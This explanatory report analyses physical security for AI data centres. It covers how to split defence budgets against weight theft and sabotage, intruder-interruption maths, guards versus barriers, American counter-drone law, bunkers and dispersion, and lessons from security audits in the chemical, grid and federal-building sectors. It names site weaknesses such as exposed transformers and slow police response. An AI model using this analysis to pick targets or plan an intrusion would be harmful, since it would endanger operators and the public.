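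How much this matters depends on how likely the mistake is. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that site C holds the weights, and the defender wants to minimise the average of the worst losses in the two cases. Spending nothing at site C is still best, and the average is 26.9. Protecting the site becomes worthwhile only if the defender puts the chance above about 16 per cent. A reliable check of what is on the site's servers would reduce the average to 24.1 if it were free, and would be worth paying for at up to about 11 per cent of the whole security budget.

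These calculations assume that the attacker knows about the forgotten copy, which a real spy might not. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) argues that it is prudent to assume a terrorist group has all the information it needs and will do as much damage as its resources allow, given that Al-Qaeda told its operatives to gather information about infrastructure. The assumption is reasonable for a foreign intelligence service with someone inside the developer. It is probably too pessimistic for a thief who wants to sell hardware, and a defender who applied it to every attacker would spend too much.

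### Displacement

The best-known example of displacement comes from aviation. American airports installed metal detectors in January 1973. Sandler and Siqueira report that hijackings fell steeply, while other kinds of hostage-taking, such as kidnapping, rose substantially. The detectors worked, but counting only hijackings would exaggerate their benefit.

Protecting one site can increase the overall expected loss. Suppose that saboteurs want publicity and don't mind whether they hit site A or site C. An attack has a 30 per cent chance of success at site A and is certain to succeed at site C, so they choose site C and cause a loss of 10. If site C's operator then cuts their chance of success there to 20 per cent, they will attack site A instead, where the expected loss is 30. The protection at site C would triple the expected loss even if it were free. Bier describes such a site as "too secure"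 compared with the others, and adds that occasional small attacks can be a sign that a defence is working.

Thresholds in security rules can have a similar effect. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If attackers moved to buildings of 99 storeys, society would gain very little. Similarly, a rule for data centres of 10 megawatts and above might lead a thief seeking model weights to target a 9-megawatt site instead. This wouldn't matter if the smaller site held nothing secret, but if it served the same model, the thief would lose nothing by moving.

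Separate owners have an extra reason to spend on security. If two landlords own equally valuable sites, each can push the attacker towards the other by adding guards. The other responds in kind, until both are paying for more guards and the attacker is as likely to choose each site as before. Bier and her co-authors found that owners who compete this way spend more in total than a single owner of both sites would. A single owner counts the losses at both sites, so it doesn't gain by moving an attack from one to the other.

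This seems to contradict Nevo's argument that AI companies will spend too little on security. But his argument is strongest for the theft of model weights, which mostly harms other people, while owners are more likely to try to outspend each other on protection against sabotage, which harms them directly. Private owners could therefore spend too much on fences against saboteurs and too little on protection against spies, even at the same site.

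Modellers also disagree about the effect of insurance. Bier suggests that an insurer covering many buildings would have less interest in measures that only move an attack from one client to another, so insurance could slow the race. Brown and Cox worry that America's government-backed terrorism insurance weakens owners' incentives to make their systems more resilient. Both effects are plausible. An insurer could reduce waste by offering larger premium discounts for measures that lower the total loss, such as spare transformers, than for ones that only make a neighbour look easier to attack.

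### Secrecy and signals

In the basic model, the defender does better by making its defences public. Bier's reason is that a defender can announce the same plan it would have followed in secret, so it can't do worse, and it may steer the attacker towards a less valuable site. In the three-site example, secrecy about the spending doesn't help either. If both sides know the sites' values and the budget, the best plan is the same whether or not the attacker can see it.

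The conclusion changes if the attacker doesn't know what each site holds. Suppose a developer has ten similar buildings and keeps secret weights in one of them. A spy who can try only one building, and doesn't know which one holds the weights, has at most a 10 per cent chance of getting them. If the developer puts heavy protection around the right building, the spy learns where to go. The protection then has to cut the spy's chance of success there below 10 per cent just to make up for revealing the location. On the spending scale in the example, that would take 2.3 units, more than the budget for all three sites.

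Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, studied a related problem in which the defender knows more than the attacker about how vulnerable each site is. Spending more on a weak site can protect it but also draw attention to its weakness. One way to avoid this is to give similar sites the same visible protection, whatever their weaknesses. A uniform exterior standard could therefore be worth having for secrecy, even if it wasted some money on sites that didn't need it.

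Bier also discusses deception. Computer security teams set up "honey pots", worthless systems that look valuable, to draw intruders away from real ones. A developer could in principle do the same by putting an impressive fence around an empty hall. This decoy would be expensive, however, and could fail as soon as an employee talked. Some attackers may also prefer a well-defended target because breaking into it brings prestige, so the fence might create a new threat.

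Some sites are easier to keep secret than others. A 500-megawatt campus is hard to hide, and Epoch AI publishes a database of the largest sites. Site B is less conspicuous, but its landlord, cloud company and customers all know something about it. The easiest thing for the developer to conceal is probably which small or shared buildings hold its most sensitive models.

For sabotage, visible protection at site A is useful because it may divert attackers to a site that matters less. For weight theft, the developer has more reason to keep the tier of each site confidential and to put the extra protection indoors, where only staff and escorted visitors can see it. A government could still publish what each tier requires, because this would not tell attackers which sites were in the top tier.

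### Standard designs and measures that cover every site

The example has so far left out the cost of designing security. Each separate design costs money because engineers have to draw it, test it and train people to use it. Suppose each design costs 0.3 units. With the original values, separate designs for sites A and B are still clearly better, leaving a worst loss of 31.4 compared with 42.7 for a single shared design. But if site B were worth 80 instead of 40, separate designs would leave a worst loss of 44.4, and the single design would be slightly better.

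Standard designs therefore make most sense for sites of similar value. A developer with twenty similar inference sites could use one design for all of them and a custom design for its training campus. Inspectors could also compare the standard sites more easily, because they would know what each one should have.

Some measures protect every site at once. Powell's framework for limited budgets includes border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which can stop attackers before they reach any target. A developer's equivalents include staff vetting, intelligence about who is planning an attack, and encryption that makes a stolen server useless. Sandler and Siqueira explain that the defender should divide spending between shared and local measures so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same benefit.

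In the three-site example, once site A's loss has fallen to the level of site B's, each further unit has to be split between the two sites. It therefore reduces the worst loss only as much as half a unit spent at one site would reduce that site's loss. A shared measure is then the better choice if, per unit, it is more than half as effective as protecting a single site. If it is 60 per cent as effective, spending the last 1.08 units on it reduces the worst loss from 23.3 to 20.9.

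Shared measures are even more attractive against theft. Sites A and B and the four other sites that serve the same model are all equally valuable to a thief, say 100 each. Dividing the budget among the six leaves an expected loss of 71.7 at each. A shared measure would now be the better choice if it were just over a sixth as effective as protecting one site. Removing the model from the four other sites would reduce the expected loss at each remaining site to 36.8 without any extra spending on security, but the developer would lose the backup that makes site B less important to saboteurs.

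Bier shows that when a defender has enough equal targets and can't tell which one an attacker prefers, none is worth protecting. The chance of an attack on each target shrinks as the number grows, but the cost of protecting it doesn't. Separate owners might still protect their own targets to push the attacker elsewhere. On his security blog, Schneier (2008) described a paper with a similar argument: protection makes sense only where it is feasible for a whole class of targets and where losing one would have very large consequences. Six copies of a secret model could meet both conditions, but thousands of ordinary data centres wouldn't.

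### Which assumptions fit compute sites

The assumption that an attacker strikes one site fits the theft of weights well, since a thief needs only one copy, but it fits sabotage less well. An armed force could attack several sites on the same night. The loss at site B depends on whether the other four are still working, so a single value for site B cannot represent it. If all five fail together, customers lose the service completely.

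Brown and Cox make the same criticism of risk estimates for power grids, where what matters is whether losing a substation causes a blackout. They want governments to calculate which investments would do most to keep the whole system working, instead of asking experts where the risk is highest.

Diminishing returns are also a doubtful assumption. If site A's barriers delay intruders by 12 minutes, it has no guards of its own and the police are 40 minutes away, another ten minutes of delay will still leave the police too late, and the next ten may achieve nothing either. Protection can jump from poor to good once the delay exceeds the response time, or once the operator hires its own guards. A plan that gives every site a little more delay might therefore waste most of the money. Bier notes that randomising can help where protection comes in indivisible pieces, as when air marshals can't be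 on every flight. A developer with one specialist patrol team and several sites could randomise the team's visits for the same reason.

Measures that stop a saboteur may do little against a spy, so security spending can't be treated as a single quantity. It is safer to make a separate plan for each kind of loss, then look for measures that appear in more than one plan.

The attacker's intentions are the hardest inputs to get. Brown and Cox cite research finding that expert forecasts of what other countries, combatants and political leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. A developer can judge consequences better, because it can at least find out which models are on which servers. This is a reason to base a site's grade more on its contents than on guesses about who wants them.

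The models also assume that each site's value stays fixed after the defender spends the budget, which isn't true of a site whose value depends on the AI models it holds. An architect should therefore plan for the most valuable AI model the site is likely to hold, and the operator should reassess the site's value before anyone loads a new one.

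## What barriers, guards and bunkers add, and what they cost

Whether an extra barrier is worth buying depends on how far away the guards or police are. A barrier helps against an intruder only if the delay the intruder still faces after being detected is longer than the time responders take to arrive.

Suppose a sensor detects an intruder who still needs 10 minutes to reach the servers and complete the attack. Guards five minutes away would arrive with five minutes to spare, but police 18 minutes away would arrive eight minutes too late. For police to arrive in time, the operator would need barriers that delay the intruder by more than eight additional minutes.

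An operator who measures police response time by driving from the station will get too low a figure, because someone must first check that the alarm is real, call the police and tell them where to go, and the officers must then get through the gate. The sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has a large concentration of data centres, wants operators and police to practise these steps. In Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, he suggests testing emergency access and whether dispatchers can reach the right person at 2 a.m. The article adds that the department responsible for the first response may have only a handful of officers available, which could lengthen the response further.

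### The chance of interrupting an intruder

Sandia's Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI) method turns this rule into a probability. The analyst picks one path into the site and lists the sensors and barriers along it. Each sensor has a probability of detecting the intruder, and each barrier adds a delay. A detection counts only if enough delay remains on the path for responders to arrive.

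Here is a simplified example with invented figures.

| Sensor | Chance of detection | Delay left on the path |
|---|---|---|
| Fence | 50% | 10 minutes |
| Outer wall | 80% | 7 minutes |
| Server room door | 90% | 3 minutes |

Together the three sensors miss 1 per cent of intruders (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1). With guards five minutes away, a detection at the fence or the wall comes in time, so the chance of interruption is 1 − 0.5 × 0.2, or 90 per cent. With police eight minutes away, as at site B, only a detection at the fence comes in time, and the chance falls to 50 per cent. With police 18 minutes away, the chance is zero, even though an alarm sounds 99 per cent of the time.

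The full method allows delays and response times to vary around an average, and includes the chance that the alarm message gets through. If a single sensor has an average of 10 minutes of delay behind it, and all the times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the average, guards who average five minutes arrive in time in about 93 per cent of cases, and police who average 18 minutes in about 10 per cent. If the sensor works 90 per cent of the time and the message gets through 95 per cent of the time, the chance of interruption falls to about 80 per cent for the guards and 8 per cent for the police.

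The analyst has to repeat this for every plausible path, because an intruder who has studied the site will take the worst-protected one. The method is also of little use for assessing insiders, who may not set off an alarm. Guards who arrive in time must still stop the intruder, so Sandia multiplies the chance of interruption by the chance that the responders then succeed. If they succeed half the time, the guards' 80 per cent chance of interrupting the intruder becomes a 40 per cent chance of stopping him. Two unarmed guards may be enough for thieves who run when anyone appears, but not for an armed group.

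### Guards or thicker doors at a remote site

Site A's police are 40 minutes away. Its existing barriers would delay attackers by 10 minutes, so its operator needs either responders on site or barriers that add at least another 31 minutes.

Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about five after allowing for leave and training. Keeping four guards on duty at all times therefore takes 20 employees. If each costs $100,000 a year, an invented figure, the team costs $2 million a year. Site A might have seven buildings and equipment yards worth protecting. If each extra minute of delay costs $200,000 at each of them, also an invented figure, adding the 31 minutes at all seven would cost about $43 million, enough to pay for the guards for nearly 22 years.

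Site C has one building and police 20 minutes away. If it also starts with 10 minutes of delay, 11 more would cost $2.2 million, little more than one year of guards. Real prices would change these totals a good deal, but one guard team can respond anywhere on a campus, whereas the operator has to buy delay for each building. Resident guards therefore suit large campuses, and extra delay suits small buildings with police fairly close. At site A, half an hour of delay may be impossible at any price around a transformer yard with no walls or roof. Each resident guard is also another person with access whom a spy could bribe.

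Remoteness also has advantages. Suppose site A has 600 metres of open ground between its boundary and its nearest building. Someone walking at two metres a second takes five minutes to cross it, so a sensor at the boundary gives resident guards five extra minutes to respond. Strangers also stand out on an empty road. At site B, people walk past the door all day, and guards can't treat them as intruders until they try to get in.

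*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on how states might deter one another from racing to build superhuman AI, recommends remote sites for another reason: an attack on one would not put a city in the crossfire. This protects the public, but it doesn't make the site any safer, and a remote site is also farther from fire stations.

### What each layer is for

A fence stops trespassers and opportunist thieves. It delays a prepared intruder only briefly, so its main use against one is as a place to put sensors. Because a tall fence is hard to cross by accident, it also rules out most innocent explanations for someone being inside.

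Vehicle barriers such as bollards and ditches keep out vehicles carrying explosives, and make it harder for thieves to bring a lorry up to the loading bay. They don't stop people on foot, but without them a car at 15 metres a second would cross site A's open ground in 40 seconds, and the site would lose most of its warning time.

Open ground gives warning of people on foot and weakens a blast before it reaches the building. It is of little use against drones, because a drone flying at 20 metres a second crosses 600 metres in 30 seconds.

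Walls provide most of the delay after detection. John Bekisz of the security consultancy Guidepost said that operators have long worried about car bombs and smuggled explosives, and that they choose features such as blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry based on each location's risk (Jones, 2026, *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*). Missiles had not been the top priority. The walls usually enclose the servers but leave transformers and cooling units outside, so a saboteur may not need to breach the strongest part of the building. The head of a hosting company in Russia said that data centres there were strengthening defences around their external engineering equipment (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*).

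Entry control, which includes badges, escorts and searches, is the layer aimed at spies and insiders. A search on the way out can find a stolen disk even if the thief has a valid badge.

Guards are the layer that can stop a person in the act. Bekisz says that some sites now give them AI tools that spot threats faster, and that some patrol with drones, driverless vehicles and wheeled robots. Such machines could raise the chance of detection at site A's boundary at fairly low cost, but the police would still have a 40-minute drive to the site.

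Drones fly over all of these layers. In IT Brew's *Drones are introducing “three-dimensional” security risks* (2026), Tom Patterson of the consultancy Accenture recommends radio-frequency scanning, which can detect and identify drones. A scanner may miss a drone that sends no radio signals, so a site that takes the threat seriously would want cameras or radar as well. Half a minute's warning is enough time to get staff away from the windows, but not for anyone to arrive from outside.

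Burying a data centre protects it against drones, aircraft and large explosions. An underground site still needs doors, staff, a power supply and a network connection, so spies and insiders have much the same opportunities as they would above ground. Its power lines and cooling equipment also have to reach the surface somewhere.

### Who may stop a drone over an American data centre

Only certain public officials, not the site's own guards, may stop a drone over an American data centre. Federal aviation and communications laws generally prevent private companies from interfering with drones, according to CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*. Even detecting drones is legally uncertain. Intercepting the signals between a drone and its pilot can raise problems under wiretapping law, and Cotton's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense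 Act*, includes a finding that private owners lack clear authority to detect, track or stop drones.

The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security have had powers against drones since 2018. The SAFER SKIES Act, which became law in December 2025, gave similar powers to state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies. The two departments published a joint rule on 1 July 2026 that sets the conditions, and the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) summarises them:

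- Officers who pass an online course may detect and track drones and warn their pilots.
- Officers who want to disrupt, seize or destroy drones must take a two-week residential course that the FBI runs in Alabama, or a shorter one if they work only at prisons.
- Agencies' own officers and employees can qualify, but contractors can't.
- Before acting, an officer must judge that there is a credible threat, and the action must be proportionate to it.
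- Each operation needs a signed plan. A critical infrastructure site can have a standing plan that lasts up to 365 days.
- An agency that switches on equipment to stop a drone must tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) within five minutes.

A standing plan would let a police department prepare for an attack on site A. But the drone would still arrive within 30 seconds of crossing the boundary, and the police are 40 minutes away. The department's power to act against it is therefore useful only if a certified officer is already on site with approved equipment. Keeping one officer on duty around the clock takes about five people. By 1 July 2026 the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, enough for about 12 such posts nationwide if the officers did nothing else. The centre had given priority to football World Cup host cities.

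Much of this equipment emits radio waves, and the joint rule also requires police agencies to get authorisation from the FCC, the federal communications regulator, before using any counter-drone system that does (FCC, 2026). On 2 July, the FCC gave qualifying agencies nationwide permission for 180 days, until about the end of December.

CTIA, a wireless trade association, challenged that decision in August. It wants explicit safeguards for lawful communications and at least a monitored trial before police start jamming, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). It also argues that the FCC can't exempt police from the ban on jamming when Congress chose not to. CTIA has an obvious interest because it represents companies whose networks a jammer could disrupt, but interference is a serious concern at site B, where thousands of people may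 be using their phones within range of a jammer.

The FAA's *Designation* (2026), a proposed rule published in May, would let operators of certain fixed sites apply for restrictions on drone flights over their sites. In the communications sector, it would cover data centres, internet exchange points and shared facilities whose peak traffic is at least 1 terabit per second. Site A might not meet that threshold, because a training campus may exchange little data with the outside world. The FAA's summary of the proposal (2026) lists information technology as a separate eligible sector, which could give site A another way to qualify.

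A drone restriction under the FAA's proposed rule would cover only the airspace within the site's property lines, normally up to 400 feet. It would not let anyone jam or capture a drone (Inside Unmanned Systems, *FAA Releases Section 2209 NPRM, Two-Tier Framework for Drone Restrictions*, 2026). Applicants would already need restricted access, security staff, monitoring and a receiver for Remote ID, the identification signal that compliant drones broadcast. The restriction would mainly keep away careless and law-abiding pilots, which should make the remaining drones easier to recognise as suspicious.

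Cotton's bill would go further and let private operators or their security staff disable drones after federal training. The Department of Homeland Security would choose the eligible sites. It would have to include nuclear plants, key substations and grid control centres, but could leave out data centres. If it chose site A, guards who already work there could act within the 30 seconds.

France has already made this change. A law passed in August 2026 lets approved operators of critical infrastructure and their contractors detect, jam and shoot down drones near designated sites, according to Reuters' *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). The main objection, also reported by Reuters, is that a falling drone can injure people or damage property and leave the company liable. That risk is much greater over site B's street than over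 site A's fields.

Until American law changes, an operator's best defences against drones are probably passive ones, such as putting screens or roofs over exposed equipment, spacing transformers apart and keeping spares. None of these requires permission to interfere with an aircraft.

### What the published costs are worth

The most specific published price is for underground building. Larry Hall, who owns the Kansas bunker company Survival Condo, told Jones that a new data centre in a nuclear-hardened underground bunker costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the price of a new one on the surface. An underground shelter the size of a Manhattan city block might cost $200 million before power, cooling and servers. The cheapest project his firm had priced was $45 million for an existing bunker of 54,000 square feet, or about $830 per square foot, so reusing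 an old bunker can cost much less than building a new one.

These are round numbers from one seller, Hall, who should know what bunkers cost but has a reason to make them sound affordable. Most of his clients also want something smaller than a city block. At his prices, the million square feet of buildings at site A would cost about $2 billion underground and $1 billion on the surface. Those totals are too rough to rely on without an engineer's estimate, because cooling 500 megawatts of equipment underground is a different problem from cooling a small bunker.

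The American Security Project estimates that the United States needs an extra $2 billion for cyber and physical defences at AI data centres by 2030. It shows no calculation, and its only source is a general guide to data centre costs from the company Encor Advisors. The estimate also doesn't separate fences and guards from software. Burying site A alone would use half of the money at Hall's prices. A government couldn't base a budget on the figure, but it is a sign that the group thinks defence is cheap next to the $500 billion or more of extra computing investment it recommends.

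Two figures from official documents cover flight restrictions and counter-drone equipment, but not guards or walls. The FAA's analysis of its proposal assumes that more than 9,000 sites of all kinds would get flight restrictions, at a total cost of $21 million to $31 million a year for applicants and government reviewers. That is about $2,300 to $3,400 a site, which even a small operator could afford. Cotton's bill would authorise $250 million over five years for counter-drone equipment. If 1,000 sites shared the money equally, each would get $50,000 a year, half the cost of one guard in the example above.

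Whether a bunker is worth its price depends on the attacker. At site A, the extra $1 billion would add almost no protection against a spy.

### Can a large site withstand a state?

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a bunker would not secure an AI project against rival states. They say nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres from hypersonic missiles, so a state determined to protect its most ambitious AI project might try to bury it. They expect construction to take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre, and total spending to reach several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be harder than at any smaller underground site, and expanding the building would be prohibitively difficult if the project later needed ten times as many chips. Rivals could still recruit insiders, hack the computers, sabotage construction or threaten something else the state values.

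The delay may be the most serious of these problems. Hall gives a milder estimate, of more than three years to build underground compared with one and a half to three on the surface. But if the largest sites keep doubling in capacity every seven months, the rate Epoch AI found, the largest site will have about six times as much capacity after 18 months. A bunker that opened 18 months late could therefore be too small to matter, even if it were well protected.

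The argument also supports the paper's wider case. Hendrycks and colleagues think mutual vulnerability would discourage any state from trying to dominate through AI, much as it discouraged nuclear attack, and they favour formal understandings not to fortify large data centres. Their engineering claims may still be right, but the paper gives no source or calculation for the construction time or the cost, and the conclusion depends heavily on both.

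Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, writes that data centres are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than oil refineries or desalination plants, which Gulf states have long protected. For him the question is whether governments will extend the same air defences to data centres. Doing so would move the cost from the operator to the state and give operators an alternative to building a bunker or having no protection. It wouldn't stop every attack, as the drone strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 showed.

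Protection that a hypersonic missile could defeat may still be useful, because few attackers have such missiles and those that do may not want to use them on a data centre. A stronger roof or a screen around the transformers could stop a small drone, so the attacker would need a larger weapon, which is scarcer and easier to trace. A state might risk being blamed for damaging a cooling unit with an anonymous drone, but not for firing a missile at another country's territory. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because hacking and covert sabotage would be enough.

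Their claim is therefore most convincing when the attacker is a state that badly wants to stop one particular project and will accept the consequences. It gives site A's owner little reason to leave the transformers exposed to other attackers.

### Hardening one site or using several

An operator can also make the loss of a site matter less, rather than making the site harder to destroy. In *When the Cloud Becomes a Target*, Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek (2026) want governments to prioritise geographic dispersion. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest way to protect data is to keep copies in different regions. Moving data within a region costs less, but he recommends paying more to keep the copies in separate regions.

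His advice is clearly right for data, although each spare copy of a secret model must also be guarded. Computing capacity is much more expensive to duplicate, because the spare site needs its own chips. If a service runs on *n* equal sites and must survive the loss of any one, it needs 1/(*n* − 1) more capacity than it uses. That is 100 per cent extra with two sites, 25 per cent with five and 10 per cent with eleven.

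Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware for a service costs $10 billion. Spreading the service over five sites, with enough spare capacity to lose one, would cost another $2.5 billion. Putting it all in a single bunker the size of site A would add about $1 billion at Hall's prices. The bunker would add less to the initial cost, but the spare chips can earn money on less urgent work until they are needed. They also protect the service against fires, floods and regional power cuts, which a bunker may not. Most operators of a public service would probably be better off with five sites, if they can find them. The American Security Project puts data centre availability at 1 per cent, so there may be little spare space to rent in an emergency.

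Spreading work across sites works well for a web service because each request is separate. If one site fails, another can answer the next request without needing the failed site's unfinished work. In training, however, the chips share the work of each small step and normally have to combine their results before they can start the next step.

Suppose that chips at two sites have to exchange 2 terabytes after each step over a link that carries 1 terabit per second. The transfer takes 16 seconds. If the calculation takes 10 seconds, the run goes at less than 40 per cent of full speed. Engineers can compress the results, exchange them less often or send them while the chips are still calculating. Developers do train across distant sites, but each of these methods complicates the work.

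Spreading a training run across several sites can make interruptions more likely. If the run needs four sites and each independently has a 1 per cent chance a year of being successfully attacked, the chance of at least one successful attack in a year is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9 per cent. However, an attack on one site would destroy only a quarter of the chips, and the other three sites might be able to resume training from the last saved version at a slower pace.

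Saving copies of the partly trained model far away is the cheapest protection for a developer with only one large site. It limits the lost work to the training done since the last save, but the developer would still have to replace a destroyed site before finishing the run.

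## Audits and tests of graded security in other sectors

A security plan works only if the site's grade is right and the guards do what the plan assumes. American auditors have checked both for years at chemical plants, substations, federal buildings and nuclear sites. As far as public records show, nobody has published a comparable audit of AI compute sites, so these audits are the best guide to what could go wrong there.

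Graded security can fail because a site is in the wrong tier, because nobody carries out the measures that the tier requires, or because a new threat defeats those measures. Each kind of failure needs a different remedy. Better data would correct a wrong tier, for example, but would not repair a camera that has been broken for months.

Companies that hold classified information are in a similar position to an AI developer with secret model weights. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, gives figures on these companies. In the 2025 fiscal year, the responsible defence agency carried out more than 4,600 security reviews and documented over 800 violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities. These totals don't single out data centres, but a government could publish similar counts for compute sites without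 naming any of them.

### Chemical plants in four tiers

In 2007 DHS began grading privately owned chemical sites under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. Sites had to report their stocks online if they held at least a set amount of any of 322 chemicals. GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) reports that DHS screened about 40,000 sites and judged about 4,400 of them high risk. DHS assigned each high-risk site to a tier and required it to submit a security plan. The plan had to meet 18 performance standards, on subjects such as perimeter security and access control, but the owner chose the measures.

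| Tier | Sites in January 2013 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest risk) | 117 | 3.4% |
| 2 | 406 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 1,040 | 29.8% |
| 4 | 1,932 | 55.3% |

DHS had separate models for chemical release, theft and sabotage. It assigned about 90 per cent of the sites to their tier because of the risk of theft.

GAO found that every part of DHS's score was incomplete. For consequence, DHS counted only human casualties, although its own rule also called for economic losses. It ignored threat at sites placed in a tier because of theft risk, and used five-year-old threat data for the others. It also treated every site as equally vulnerable, whatever its location or security. DHS didn't use owners' own assessments of their weaknesses because officials had noticed that owners tended to overstate or understate them.

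A scheme that counted only casualties would put most compute sites in the bottom tier or leave them out. DHS's decision to leave vulnerability out of its tiers, and consider it only later when it reviewed plans and inspected sites, is easier to defend. If good locks lowered a site's tier, the owner could remove them once the new grade arrived. Tiers should therefore not depend on measures that the owner can easily remove, but they should reflect lasting features such as site A's distance from the police, which DHS also left out.

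Errors in the model also put sites in the wrong tier. In February 2011, more than three years after DHS began sorting sites, the people running the model reported that it contained incorrect data about chemical releases. DHS lowered the tier of about 250 sites, and about 100 of them then left the programme.

Checking plans took much longer than assigning tiers. DHS had devoted about $442 million to the programme by the end of the 2012 fiscal year, but didn't start telling owners that it had approved their plans until December 2012. GAO estimated that checking the remaining 3,120 or so plans would take another seven to nine years. Until its plan was checked, a site could be in the right tier even though no inspector had confirmed that its security was adequate.

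GAO's next audit, in 2015, found significant improvements, but DHS still couldn't be reasonably sure that it had identified all the highest-risk sites, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2015), a specialist blog. GAO also estimated that owners had misreported the area at risk for about 2,700 of the 6,400 sites with some threat of a toxic release. GAO found that by 2018, about 11 years into the programme, DHS had revised its scoring of threat, vulnerability and consequence and had begun checking what owners reported.

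Congress then let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. DHS could no longer make owners declare their chemicals, submit plans or admit inspectors, and it stopped checking their staff against the government's terrorist watch list. Owners could choose whether to keep their fences and guards. It is hard to know how many relaxed their security, because the inspections had stopped too. New sites no longer had to declare themselves, so the list of high-risk sites began to go out of date.

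### Substations after Metcalf

On 16 April 2013, attackers with rifles fired from outside the fence of the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and damaged 17 transformers. The fence was meant to keep people out and gave no protection against bullets. The damage cost about $15 million, but grid operators rerouted power and avoided a major blackout.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered a mandatory standard in March 2014, and the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability standards, produced CIP-014. The standard was meant to protect the most critical facilities, according to FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014). FERC's rule took effect on 26 January 2015, 21 months after the shooting.

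CIP-014 selects substations in two stages, starting with voltage and connections. The first stage includes every transmission substation operating at 500 kilovolts or more. It also includes any operating at 200 to 499 kilovolts that connects to at least three others and whose lines total more than 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts is worth 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 is worth 1,300. Five 230-kilovolt lines therefore exceed the threshold with 3,500 points, but four total only 2,800. A few other substations are included because a nuclear plant or an important operating limit depends on them.

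The owner then has to analyse whether losing any one of these substations could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading failures in the grid. NERC's *Reliability Standard CIP-014-2* requires a threat assessment and a security plan only for the substations whose loss could do so.

Simulating the loss of a substation is a better way to judge consequence than adding up points for floor area and staff. But CIP-014 only considers consequences for the grid. If two 230-kilovolt lines fed site A's substation, the substation would score 1,400 points and be excluded at the first stage, even though losing it would cut off grid power to billions of dollars' worth of chips.

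The same narrow focus caused an argument in December 2022. A firearms attack in North Carolina cut power to about 45,000 customers, and damage to substations in Washington state later that month caused more than 14,000 outages, Utility Dive reported. The attacks late that year had no impact on the bulk power system, according to Industrial Cyber's *NERC 2023 State of Reliability*, so the substations weren't critical by CIP-014's test.

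FERC asked NERC whether the thresholds and owners' risk assessments were adequate, and whether all substations should have a minimum level of protection. The case for a minimum was that attacks were increasing and that local blackouts hurt people even when the wider grid keeps working. In April 2023 NERC advised against widening the thresholds because it thought the standard had the right focus. It also thought a uniform "bright line" minimum was unlikely to be effective, but accepted that more data might show that other types of substation needed assessing.

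NERC's answer is reasonable if the aim is to protect the grid as a whole. A cheap minimum standard, such as a better fence and a camera, would not have stopped the bullets at Metcalf, and building walls around every substation would be expensive. But NERC's answer does little for a town that depends on one small substation.

The 2022 attacks are also weak evidence of displacement. Investigators said that two men charged over the Washington attacks wanted a blackout so they could burgle a business. A small local substation was enough for that, regardless of how well utilities protected the large ones.

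The review did lead to changes in how owners assess risk. NERC's *Project 2023-06 CIP-014 Risk Assessment Refinement* held its first ballots on a new version, CIP-014-4, in July 2024. The agenda for NERC's *Board of Trustees Mid-year Meeting* (2026) listed it for adoption on 17 June 2026. FERC approved it on 10 September, according to a consultant's blog post, Ampyx Cyber's *CIP-014-4 Approved* (2026). The new version adds a 1,500-foot proximity rule, probably to make owners consider neighbouring substations that one attack could disable together. The deadline is 1 October 2028, nearly six years after FERC asked for the review.

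According to Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), FERC's 2026 audits of grid security found another grading problem, in which control centres shared by several power companies were rated low-impact. If each company counts only its own plants, they can all give a low rating to a centre that could shut down every plant. Site B could have the same problem if several developers rented space there and each assessed only its own racks.

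Large AI data centres may soon come under NERC's authority because FERC is concerned that sudden changes in their electricity demand can destabilise the grid. POWER's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026) reports that in July 2026 FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory standards for large computing loads by the end of the year. The order does not address intruders, but it could lead to the data centres themselves being registered, which could give NERC a list of the largest compute sites and some power to audit them.

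### Covert tests of guards in federal buildings

The Federal Protective Service, part of DHS, oversees about 13,000 contract guards who screen visitors to federal buildings. For GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025), investigators went to 14 buildings, 11 of them in the top two security levels. They tried 27 times to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, and the guards missed the item 13 times.

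GAO chose the buildings for variety, so the result isn't a national failure rate. Even if the sample had been random, 27 tests would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 31 to 66 per cent. The service's own tests make the result more convincing. GAO analysed 488 from the 2020 to 2023 fiscal years, in which guards missed about half the items. In earlier internal tests, which GAO reported in 2010, guards found the item in only 18 of 53.

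The service didn't record enough detail to learn much from these failures. It gave "human factor" as the cause in more than 80 per cent of cases, including some where the description pointed to equipment problems or a badly done second search. Government Executive (2025) reported that the House of Representatives voted 402–0 in 2025 for a bill that would require retraining for guards who fail and a standard process for analysing the results.

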